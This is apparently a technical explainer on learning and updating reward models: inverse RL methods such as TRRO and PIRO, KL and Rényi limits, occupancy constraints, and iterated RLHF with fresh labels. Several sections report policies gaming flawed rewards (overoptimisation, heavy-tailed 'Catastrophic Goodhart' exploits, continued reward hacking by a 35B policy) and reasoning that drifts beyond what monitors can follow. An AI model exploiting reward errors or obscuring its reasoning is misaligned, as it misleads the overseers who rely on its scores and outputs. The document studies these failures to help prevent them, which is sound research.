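$$\ell(\theta) = J(\pi_E, r_\theta) - J(\pi_\theta, r_\theta)$$

$J(\pi_E, r_\theta)$ is the expert's return under the candidate reward. $J(\pi_\theta, r_\theta)$ is the return of the best policy for that reward, plus its randomness bonus. To find it, the designers would have to train a new policy for every candidate. Chen and colleagues therefore use a *surrogate*, a cheaper stand-in for $\ell$ that keeps the old policy:

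$$\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta) = J(\pi_E, r_\theta) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}, r_\theta)$$

The surrogate and the true objective have the same value and slope at the old reward. Further away, the surrogate overestimates the objective because it subtracts the old policy's return, which is lower than the return of the best policy for the new reward.

In the help-desk example, the surrogate's error grows with the size of the step. Both replies start at 0, so the old policy picks each half the time. The step then raises the correct answer by $e$ and lowers the apology by $e$. With $e = 0.1$, the surrogate is −0.593 and the true log-likelihood is −0.598. With $e = 1$, the surrogate is +0.31, which would mean a probability above 100%, while the true value is −0.13.

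To correct for the optimism, Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to $e$, now defined as the largest change in the reward of any action in any situation:

$$\ell(\theta_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; \ell_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{new}}) - C\,e$$

$$C = \frac{2|\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{|\mathcal{A}|\,\big[(5-\gamma)R + (2-\gamma)(1+\gamma)\log|\mathcal{A}|\big]}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

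Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions, which must be finite, and every reward lies between $-R$ and $R$. The rest of the argument is the same as in 2015. At the old reward the penalty is zero and the surrogate is exact, so choosing the reward that maximises the right-hand side can't reduce $\ell$. Repeating the step gives $\ell(\theta_0) \le \ell(\theta_1) \le \ell(\theta_2) \le \cdots$. The proof also assumes that the designers find the exactly optimal policy for each new reward before they update again.

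### The exact rule never moves

The constant $C$ is very large. With 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, its first term is $8/0.01 = 800$ and its second is $(16.4 + 11.59)/0.0001 \approx 279{,}900$, so $C$ is about 280,700.

The surrogate can't gain enough to offset such a penalty. As with the capped term, a reward change of at most $e$ moves any policy's return by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. The surrogate is the expert's return minus the old policy's, apart from a randomness bonus that doesn't change, so it gains at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$. The first term of $C$ alone makes the penalty at least $2|\mathcal{A}|e/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is larger than this gain for any $\gamma$ above 0. In the example with 4 actions, a change of size $e$ raises the surrogate by at most $20e$ but adds a penalty of about $280{,}700e$.

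So the reward that maximises the right-hand side is always the old one. If TRRO is followed exactly, it never changes the reward, and that is the only reason the guarantee that $\ell$ never decreases holds. In a footnote, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can get stuck at the old reward. They describe this as a known limitation of such algorithms that calls for a wider search. But the inequality above holds for changes of every size, so a wider search would find nothing better.

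The 2015 method avoids this because its penalty grows with the square of a small step. If a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, the penalty for shifting one to 51% is 0.0002 nats, and the penalty for shifting it to 52% is four times as large. The gain only doubles, so it always exceeds the penalty when the step is small enough. TRRO's penalty grows in proportion to the step, as the gain does, so shrinking the step doesn't make the gain exceed the penalty.

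A squared penalty would also work for rewards. The surrogate's error is the amount by which the old policy falls short of the best policy for the new reward. For policies of this form, the shortfall is the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, summed with discounting over the situations that the old policy visits. A reward change of at most $e$ moves each $Q$ value by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, and a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, then limits the divergence in each situation to $e^2/2(1-\gamma)^2$. This gives

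$$\ell(\theta_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; \ell_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{new}}) - \frac{e^2}{2(1-\gamma)^3}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty is $500e^2$. If the expert and the policy never take the same action in the same situation, some reward change gains the full $20e$. A step of $e = 0.02$ then guarantees that $\ell$ rises by at least 0.2. As the policy comes to resemble the expert, the available gain shrinks, and so do the steps guaranteed to raise $\ell$. The penalty no longer depends on the number of actions. This matters for language models, because the original $C$ is about 13 billion for a model that chooses among 50,000 word fragments, with the same $\gamma$ and $R$.

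### PIRO, the practical version

Chen and colleagues recognise that $C$ is often too large to use, so their practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), replaces it and uses the penalty $\mu\bar e$, where $\bar e$ is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the new and old rewards. The sum covers only a sample of actions from the expert and the current policy, so the reward for an action outside the sample can change by any amount without increasing the penalty.

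The algorithm adjusts the coefficient $\mu$ to keep $\bar e$ near a target, which was 0.5 in the main experiments. If an update changed the reward by more than 0.75, the algorithm multiplied $\mu$ by 1.5 for the next update, and if the change was below 0.33, it divided $\mu$ by 1.5. An oversized update still takes effect and only raises the penalty on the next one, so the change in reward has no fixed cap. Between reward updates, the policy trains for a while with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm, but does not reach the exact optimum that the proof requires.

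A separate experiment compared the adaptive coefficient with the theoretical one on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole. The theoretical formula gives $C$ as about 111,374, while the adaptive version kept it between 0.001 and 10. The adaptive run averaged a reward of 313.6 and the theoretical run 19.1, roughly what random pushes achieve. Chen and colleagues report that the theoretical run improved somewhat, though slowly and unsteadily. An exact maximiser wouldn't have moved, so the movement presumably came from the approximations, such as finite gradient steps.

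It is also unclear how much the penalty limits changes to the reward in PIRO. According to the listed settings, the main experiments use one gradient step on the reward per round. As written, the algorithm takes that step from the old reward, where $\bar e$ is zero and has no well-defined slope, so the penalty can't limit the step. The low learning rate of 0.0001 or less would then be the limit, unless the released code differs. Varying the target between 0.1 and 1 made little difference to the results, which fits this reading but could also mean that the method is robust.

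### Results in simulated robots

The main tests covered nine simulated robot tasks. The learner was usually given a single recording of an expert and never had access to the true reward, which Chen and colleagues used only to score the final policies. They averaged five runs per task and compared PIRO with 12 other methods. The most similar method is ML-IRL, which optimizes the same likelihood objective but shrinks its reward updates on a preset schedule.

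| Task | Expert | Best other method | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged walking) | 5,926 | 5,382 | 5,382 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid (two-legged walking) | 5,501 | 5,573 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Hopper (one-legged hopping) | 3,633 | 3,536 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| AntMaze, medium | 26.9 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| AntMaze, large | 11.5 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 1,063 | 44 | −251 | 254 |

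In the walking and hopping tasks, ML-IRL already came close to the expert's score, and PIRO scored between 1% and 18% higher than ML-IRL. On Hopper, PIRO lost to GAIL, an *adversarial* method, which trains a reward to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's and trains the policy to make the two hard to distinguish. The difference was much bigger in the mazes, where only PIRO got anywhere near the expert, although its scores still fluctuated during training. Each round of PIRO took about as much computation as a round of ML-IRL and many times more than a round of GAIL.

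Chen and colleagues also applied PIRO to videos of meerkats in a zoo. Because nobody knows the meerkats' true reward, they could only check whether the simulated animals visited the same parts of the enclosure as the real ones. PIRO had the lowest error on this measure. Similarly, designers of a language model can compare its behaviour with the demonstrations but can't look up the right scores.

### Fitting the reward step to the policy

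Another way to secure real progress is to let the policy determine how far the reward moves. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this in three stages:

1. Move the reward a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target that is high where the expert goes more often than the policy, and low where the policy goes more often.
2. Improve the policy for this provisional reward, but only within a KL limit around the old policy. The calculation also produces a number $\lambda \ge 0$, the price that the limit puts on each nat of change.
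3. Cut the reward step from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/(1+\lambda)$.

If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 4, the reward ends up only a tenth of the way to the target. The new policy is the best of all policies for the corrected reward, whereas for the provisional reward it was the best only among those within the KL limit.

The proof depends on reward shaping. Training with a KL penalty is equivalent to training without one on a blend of the provisional reward and the logarithm of the old policy's probabilities. For policies of the exponential form above, that logarithm equals the old reward plus a potential-based bonus. The bonus cancels, leaving a blend of the provisional and old rewards that is exactly the corrected reward. Each round therefore begins with a matched reward and policy, as TRRO also requires, but the policy does not need to be completely retrained.

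Over eight simulated tasks, with 20 runs each, the method's typical score was 0.79, where 1 is the expert's level. GAIL came second with 0.33. Giving GAIL the same strict limit on policy changes didn't close the gap, and removing the reward correction also gave poor results. The guarantee of steady progress assumes an exact comparison between the expert's behaviour and the policy's. In realistic tasks a neural network has to estimate that comparison, so Diwan and colleagues don't claim that the guarantee carries over perfectly.

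An earlier method with almost the same name, from Cao and Xie's *Trust-region inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), instead addresses control problems and games whose equations of motion have a known form. It chooses each parameter update by solving a small optimisation problem, using first and second derivatives obtained from those equations. Chen and colleagues consider this line of work hard to scale because it requires knowledge of how the system behaves.

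### Language models

Chen and colleagues left language models to future work, and no one seems to have tested TRRO's bound on one since. Inverse reinforcement learning more generally has been applied to language models. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how to learn a reward and a policy together from human-written responses, by training the reward to distinguish those responses from the model's own. *rePIRL* (2026) uses the approach to train a reward model for the individual steps of a chain of reasoning.

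*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) instead limits which features the reward can use. Its method, PARED, learns a reward from demonstrations using only a small set that a practitioner has chosen, so that people can inspect the result. A KL penalty then restrains the policy. The reward can't drift towards features outside the set, but it can still weight the chosen features wrongly.

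### What the demonstrations contribute

If the penalty lets the reward function change, the method guarantees stable progress towards a fixed set of demonstrations, which alone determine the direction of change. Each update follows the slope of $\ell$, raising the reward for whatever the expert does more often than the policy and lowering it for whatever the policy does more often. If the help-desk policy starts to apologise and the expert never does, the next update makes apologies less rewarding, which a frozen reward model could not do.

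Suppose the designers replace the expert's replies with a log of replies that drew no complaints, most of them apologies. Every condition of the proof still holds and $\ell$ never falls, but the same procedure now makes apologies more probable with each update. Smaller steps would only slow this down, because nothing limits the total change. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar point about KL limits on policies, which reduce the damage from a flawed reward but don't fix the reward itself.

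The protection against exploits also weakens once the reward stops learning. Diwan and colleagues froze their learned rewards and trained policies on them from scratch. The score fell from 0.91 to 0.63 on Ant and from 0.49 to 0.36 on Hopper, but barely changed in a simple maze. With AIRL, an adversarial method meant to produce reusable rewards, the score on Ant fell from 0.59 to 0.10. Some of these losses may come from an unlucky start in training rather than exploitation, but either way the rewards had worked better with the policies they were trained alongside than with new ones.

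Fixed demonstrations also limit what the system can learn. The likelihood of the demonstrations is highest when the policy copies the expert, mistakes included, and the recordings give no direct evidence about situations the expert never faced. The *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* tutorial argues, however, that a policy trained on an inferred reward can depart from the demonstrations in ways that still serve the expert's purpose. The old recordings can't show whether a particular departure serves that purpose, so designers need fresh judgements of what the policy now does.

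## KL constraints and how far a new reward can move behaviour

Updating a reward model changes the policy trained on it, and designers need to know by how much. The term "KL constraint" can refer to either of two relevant limits. One keeps the policy's responses close to those of a reference policy, as in the usual RLHF objective. The other keeps the new reward model's predictions close to the old one's. An update can stay well within either limit and still greatly change the policy's behaviour.

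### From a change in score to a change in behaviour

Take the KL-penalised objective for a single prompt, so that the policy $\pi$ only has to assign a probability to each response $y$. (Many papers write $\beta$ for the penalty rate $\tau$.) Consider the policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\tau)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\tau)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

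$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tau\log Z - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The choice of policy doesn't affect $Z$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. It multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\tau)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Now suppose an update changes no score by more than $e$. Each multiplier $\exp(r/\tau)$ changes by a factor of at most $\exp(e/\tau)$. So does $Z$, which is an average of the multipliers. In the worst case one rises while the other falls, so

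$$\exp(-2e/\tau) \;\le\; \frac{\pi^*_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi^*_{\text{old}}(y)} \;\le\; \exp(2e/\tau)$$

With $e = 0.05$, no response becomes more than about 2.7 times as likely at $\tau = 0.1$, or about 22,000 times as likely at $\tau = 0.01$. Suppose the help-desk policy apologises once in 10,000 replies, and an update raises the apology's score by 0.05 and lowers every other score by 0.05. The new policy apologises about three times in 10,000 replies at $\tau = 0.1$, and in 69% of replies at $\tau = 0.01$.

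Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved the same bound in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* to show that a sampled response reveals little about any one person's data. This is true if adding that person's data hardly changes any response's probability. Their analysis also covers imperfect training. If every probability is within a factor of 1.5 of its ideal value, the limit grows by a factor of $1.5^2$, or 2.25. Nobody can check that condition for every possible response from a language model.

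The bound limits good updates as much as bad ones. If the policy gives a harmful reply half the time and $\tau = 0.1$, an update with $e = 0.05$ can't reduce that rate below 27%.

Without a penalty there is no such bound, because a tiny change in reward can reverse the order of two nearly tied actions and make behaviour jump from one to the other. Xu (2025) proved in *The Policy Cliff* that a bonus for randomness removes this jump. The bonus works like a KL penalty whose reference picks every action equally often. With a bonus rate of $\alpha$, a reward change of at most $e$ shifts the probability of any set of actions by at most $e/2\alpha(1-\gamma)$. For a single reply with $e = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is 25 percentage points. For a long task with $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula gives 2,500 points, which sets no limit because a probability can't change by more than 100.

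### Limiting the change in the reward model

To limit the reward model directly, designers can fit it to the new labels and subtract a penalty for disagreeing with its predecessor. For a pair of responses, let $p$ be the old model's probability that the first one wins and $q$ the new model's. The KL divergence from the new prediction to the old is

$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

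If the correct answer's lead over an apology falls from 2 points to 1, its predicted chance of winning falls from 0.88 to 0.73, and the divergence is about 0.08 nats. The table compares this update with two others. The last column gives the best policy's share of correct answers at $\tau = 0.1$, if the reference policy picks each reply half the time.

| Lead of the correct answer | Predicted chance of winning | KL, new to old | Policy's share of correct answers |
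|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 1 | 88% → 73% | 0.083 | Above 99.99% before and after |
| 10 → 5 | 99.995% → 99.3% | 0.027 | Above 99.99% before and after |
| 0.25 → −0.25 | 56% → 44% | 0.031 | 92% → 8% |

The update in the top row changes the policy's behaviour very little, while the one in the bottom row reverses it with less than half the KL divergence. The predictions depend on the lead itself, but the policy depends on the lead divided by $\tau$, so a small $\tau$ magnifies changes near a tie. Designers could allow for this by dividing every lead by $\tau$ before computing the divergence, so that they compare the policies the two reward models produce.

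One way to apply such a penalty is distillation, where the new model trains partly on the old model's predicted probabilities. This penalises the KL divergence in the opposite direction. A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, so designers can train it like any other language model, with its previous version as the reference for the penalty.

None of this seems to be standard practice. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes a related method for a reward model that scores computer-generated images. The model had to learn preferences about the output of newer image generators without losing its earlier ones. Before each update, the method removes the part of the step that conflicts with the earlier preferences. This limits only the direction of each step, so a long enough step can still disturb those preferences.

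### When the reference moves

The $\exp(2e/\tau)$ bound assumes that the reference stays fixed. If designers make each round's policy the reference for the next round, the multipliers build up:

$$\pi_K(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(y) + r_2(y) + \dots + r_K(y)}{\tau}\right)$$

Ten rounds with the same reward at $\tau = 0.1$ produce the same policy as one round at $\tau = 0.01$. An error of 0.05 that persists through all ten rounds can therefore make a response 22,000 times as likely, even though each round can make it at most 2.7 times as likely. The effects of old rewards also persist. If five rounds favoured apologies by 0.2 points, it takes five rounds that disfavour them by 0.2 points to cancel the effect.

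Some training algorithms update the reference policy at every step, so they limit only how far each update moves from the previous policy. In *Guaranteed Trust Region Optimization via Two-Phase KL Penalization*, Zentner, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that a KL penalty alone is nearly enough to enforce this limit. Adding a short repair phase guaranteed it, with fewer than 5% more training steps. In *TROLL*, Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025) strictly limit how far a language model's probabilities can move for each token it produces. If an update exceeds the limit, they replace the new probabilities with a blend of old and new that stays within it. On mathematics problems, this beat the clipping used in proximal policy optimisation by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points. Both methods make training steadier, but neither limits how far the policy can move over many updates.

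In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the reference also determines the reward. DPO trains the policy on preference data without a separate reward model and, as Becker and colleagues note, without having the policy generate responses during training. It reads the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards. Any policy is the best one for the *implicit reward*

$$\hat r(y) = \tau\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

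plus a constant that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. With $\tau = 0.1$, a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference has an implicit reward of 0.23. DPO adjusts the policy until these implicit rewards predict the raters' choices.

Suppose the designers now replace the reference with the current policy. Every ratio becomes 1 and every implicit reward becomes 0, so the implicit reward model predicts 50% for every pair, including pairs it had already learned. If training continues on the same labels, the policy learns them a second time. Fitting labels that favour the correct answer 88% of the time requires an implicit reward lead of 2 points. At $\tau = 0.1$, each full round multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the apology by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, with no new evidence. A partial refresh only slows this down. If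 the reference moves a tenth of the way towards the policy, measured in log probabilities, the lead drops to 1.8 and training restores it to 2.

### Rare responses with enormous scores

A KL limit with a fixed reference also limits how far the average true reward can fall, provided the true reward has a limited range. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this fact to limit how much of an old skill a model can lose while it learns a new one. When the KL divergence between two policies is $d$ nats, the probabilities they give any set of responses differ by at most $\sqrt{d/2}$, by Pinsker's inequality. If the true reward runs from 0 to 1, its average can fall by at most the same amount. This bound is 0.1 for a divergence of 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats it reaches 1, the reward's full range, and guarantees nothing. The divergence for a whole response is the sum over its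 tokens, so 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats over 500 tokens, which allows the average reward to fall by 0.5.

The learned reward may have no such range. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty still works when a few errors in the reward are huge, which depends on how quickly large values become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. When the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

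Such a policy can be constructed by choosing a high reward threshold $t$ and setting the total probability of responses that score above it to $10/t$, while keeping relative probabilities the same among those responses and among the rest. The responses above the threshold then contribute at least 10 points to the average reward. The table shows the resulting KL divergence when the reference policy exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$, which is heavy-tailed, and $e^{-t}$, which is not.

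| Threshold | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | Rényi divergence of order 2, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.092 | 9.99 | 86 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0099 | 10.0 | 977 |

With a heavy tail, the same gain takes less KL divergence as the threshold rises. Nearly all of the policy's replies are the same as before, so its true reward hardly changes while its measured reward rises sharply. Heavy tails also invalidate the earlier derivation because they make $Z$ infinite, so there is no best policy and the $\exp(2e/\tau)$ bound doesn't apply. By the same construction, if the damage done by the reference policy's rare replies is heavy-tailed, a policy at almost no KL distance from it can do far more damage on average.

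The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B, scored very highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of its replies would move 13.35 nats from the original policy and gain only about 0.02 points.

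Light-tailed errors don't make the KL penalty sufficient, however. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is unbounded. But the true reward fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on it. A bounded reward function would rule out the heavy-tailed failure, but it can cause other problems. For example, a stock-trading agent with a clipped reward has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

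Another option is to change the divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while Rényi divergence averages a power of it, so a few very large ratios dominate the Rényi result. In the table, the order-2 Rényi divergence rises with the threshold. For tails that shrink at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$ for some $\theta > 0$, a fixed limit on Rényi divergence provably allows only a finite gain in measured reward.

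They tested this on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, with a stronger reward model standing in for the true reward. Ordinary scores looked light-tailed, so they raised them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power to make the tails heavy. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they usually rose and levelled off. Part of this stability may come from a stronger penalty, because every run used the same penalty rate and Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises.

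### Limiting the situations a policy reaches

A policy can stay close to its reference at every step and still reach very different states after many steps. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a simulated insulin controller whose reward overweights the cost of insulin. The policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

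They propose to limit the change in a policy's *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time it spends in each situation taking each action. They measure this change with the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$, the average ratio of new to old occupancy minus 1. Suppose the learned reward has a correlation of $\rho$ with the true reward under the reference policy's behaviour. If $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{learned}}$ are the gains over the reference policy, each in standard deviations of its own reward, then

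$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\Delta_{\text{learned}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, $\chi^2 = 1$ and a learned gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. The bound also suggests keeping the penalty proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ after a reward update, so a drop in correlation from 0.9 to 0.5 would roughly double the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that limits on action probabilities alone generally can't provide such a guarantee.

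The table gives the true reward in two of their tests, where higher is better. For the chatbot, a larger reward model served as the true reward.

| Limit | Insulin control (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | −599 | 9.16 |
| Reference policy, no further training | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −48.9 | Same as on actions |
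| Chi-squared on occupancy | −47.6 | Same as on actions |

For single replies the two kinds of limit are the same, so the difference matters mainly for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. The method's practical drawbacks are that designers have to train an extra network to estimate the divergence and don't know $\rho$ without access to the true reward. The table shows the best penalty rate for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify only because they had the true reward.

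### What the limit costs

A tighter limit can prevent useful learning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) reports that the strongest KL penalty tested, at a rate of 0.1, substantially lowered a model's accuracy in mathematics compared with weaker penalties. The penalties were meant to preserve earlier knowledge, but mixing in at least 0.5% of the earlier training data worked better than every KL penalty on a test of science questions. The weaker penalties did better on coding accuracy.

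Whether the KL penalty does more good than harm depends on the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared an ordinary reward model with one trained not to overrate unfamiliar responses. Policies trained on the ordinary model did much better with the penalty, and those trained on the pessimistic model did better without it.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied models that reason in text before answering and receive reward only for a correct final answer. Such models sometimes drift into wording that people can't follow, which makes their reasoning hard to monitor. Sullivan and Koller defined drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model's output, and proved that for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher maximum reward.

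For example, suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time. A model that is right 99% of the time has a drift of about 1.2 nats, and one that is right 99.99% of the time has a drift of about 3.0. Perfect accuracy requires infinite drift, because the model then gives zero probability to answers that people do give. Every finite cap therefore reduces the achievable reward, but in this case a cap of 3 nats loses only about 0.01% of it. The theorem doesn't determine how much reward a given cap loses on real tasks, and Sullivan and Koller haven't tested this experimentally. They also acknowledge that the drift can be entirely in the answers, with the wording of the reasoning unchanged. They argue that if a model gave human-sounding reasoning followed by correct answers on problems people usually get wrong, the words would no longer have their usual meaning.

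The RLHF penalty measures divergence in the other direction, from the policy to the reference, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. In the same example, with people as the reference, a policy that is always right is only $\log(1/0.6)$, or 0.51 nats, away. A finite KL budget can therefore allow the maximum reward, but harder tasks need a larger budget. If the reference finds the right answer once in ten billion attempts, a policy that always gives it is 23 nats away.

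## Retraining the reward model on fresh human labels

Designers also need fresh human judgements, because a KL limit can't show whether the reward model's scores are right. In *iterated RLHF*, they collect judgements of the policy's current outputs in batches and refit the reward model after each batch.

### One round of the loop

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write round $k$ as a short algorithm:

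1. The latest policy, $\pi_{k-1}$, writes two responses to each prompt.
2. Raters pick the better response in each pair.
3. The designers fit a new reward model $r_k$ to the comparisons.
4. They train a policy against $r_k$, which gives $\pi_k$.

Suppose the help-desk assistant's first reward model overrates apologies, and the policy apologises in most replies. In the next round, raters compare apologies with the occasional correct answer and prefer the answer, so the retrained reward model scores apologies lower.

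The correction depends on the policy still producing some replies that are better than apologies. If 1% of its replies are correct answers, a batch of 1,000 pairs contains about 20 that pair a correct answer with an apology. If only one reply in 10,000 is correct, the batch probably contains no such pairs, and raters can only compare apologies with each other.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues gathered labels throughout training. When they gathered all the labels at the start instead, their Pong agent fell into endless rallies. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also gathered labels throughout training, for a language-model assistant at Anthropic, and updated the reward model and policy about once a week. They did this because their reward models were unreliable for high-scoring responses, which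 were rare in the original data.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues wanted to know whether the loop ends overoptimisation or just replaces one exploit with another. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger "gold" model, here with 7 billion parameters, stood in for the raters. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, using eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which used four seeds.

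The KL penalty was only 0.0001 points per nat, so a policy 200 nats from its starting point lost 0.02 points. Any protection therefore had to come mainly from three design choices.

| Choice | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to fit the reward model | The latest batch, all batches, or a fixed-size sample from all batches | All batches worked best |
| Reward used to train the policy | The latest model, the average or lowest score across all models, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with 70M models, while combining scores helped with 160M models |
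| Policy at the start of each round | The original imitation-trained model, the latest policy, or a point in between | The original model worked best |

In the first round, the gold score dropped sharply once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the original and then turned negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at these distances, whichever comparisons the reward model used. Pooling all batches gave the highest scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats.

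Pooling also gave the reward model more data. By the fourth round, the pooled data contained four batches, while the alternatives used the equivalent of one. The fixed-size sample of old and new comparisons did only slightly better than the latest batch alone, so most of the benefit seems to come from the amount of data. This fits the earlier finding that more comparisons reduce overoptimisation. Pooling requires more training, since the four refits together process ten batches instead of four.

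Combining reward models is another way to keep what was learned in earlier rounds. If the first model scores an apology at 0.9 and the second scores it at 0.2, their average is 0.55 and their minimum is 0.2. With the minimum, a bad response scores well only if every model overrates it, but a good new kind of answer scores poorly if any old model underrates it. With 70M reward models, averaging the scores or the weights brought no significant gain over the latest model alone. With 160M models, using the average or minimum score improved results substantially and came close to the results from pooled data by the fourth round. Both methods require running every past reward model on every response during training.

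The choice of starting policy mattered because overoptimised policies were hard to repair. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Long training had also made their responses less varied, which left little for a better reward model to select from. Starting partway between the previous round's starting and final policies gave steady improvement but couldn't repair the runs that had overoptimised most.

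For most methods, gains shrank after three rounds, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after four. In every round, the distribution of the reward model's scores diverged from the gold model's once the policy had changed enough, so each refit is only reliable for a limited amount of policy change.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) similarly found that retraining a reward model on exploits they had already discovered did not prevent further reward hacking by a 35-billion-parameter policy.

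The loop is also not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if training a policy on it and refitting it to that policy's outputs gives the same model back. A known theorem guarantees convergence to a stable model, but only if a small change in the reward model causes a proportionately small change in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally violates that condition. With a penalty rate as low as theirs, the $\exp(2e/\tau)$ bound allows a score change of 0.05 to make a response $e^{1000}$ times as likely, which is effectively no limit. Even a stable reward model could be badly wrong about responses that its policy never gives.

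### How old data and restarts limit drift

Pooling and restarting limit drift because they keep fixed some of what determines each new reward model, but they don't limit how much scores can change in one round. Wolf and colleagues trained each reward model from the same initial weights instead of from its predecessor, so a score could change by any amount between rounds.

One way to limit how much the reward model changes is to pool new labels with old ones. If the model is flexible enough, its predicted chance that an answer beats an apology matches how often the answer wins in the training data. Suppose three batches favour the answer 88% of the time, and a fourth batch of the same size, from careless raters, always favours the apology. A model trained only on the latest batch gives the answer a near-zero chance of winning, while a model trained on all four gives it 66%. The pooled figure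 falls to 53% after a second bad batch and 44% after a third, at which point the model scores the apology higher.

In round $k$, the newest batch makes up $1/k$ of the data, so it can move the prediction by at most $1/k$. Like the earlier step limits of a half, a third and a quarter, these limits shrink too slowly to cap the total change. If biased labels keep coming, they will eventually dominate the prediction. Reserving a fixed share of the weight for trusted comparisons permanently limits the effect of biased labels. If trusted comparisons always carry 60% of the weight, the answer's predicted chance can't fall below 53%, whatever the other 40% contains.

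The same protection slows useful changes. If customers come to prefer shorter replies, three old batches will outweigh the first new one. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes work that treats preferences as changing over time and gives old comparisons exponentially less weight. In theory this bounds the loss from outdated labels, and in the experiments ordinary DPO got worse as preferences changed.

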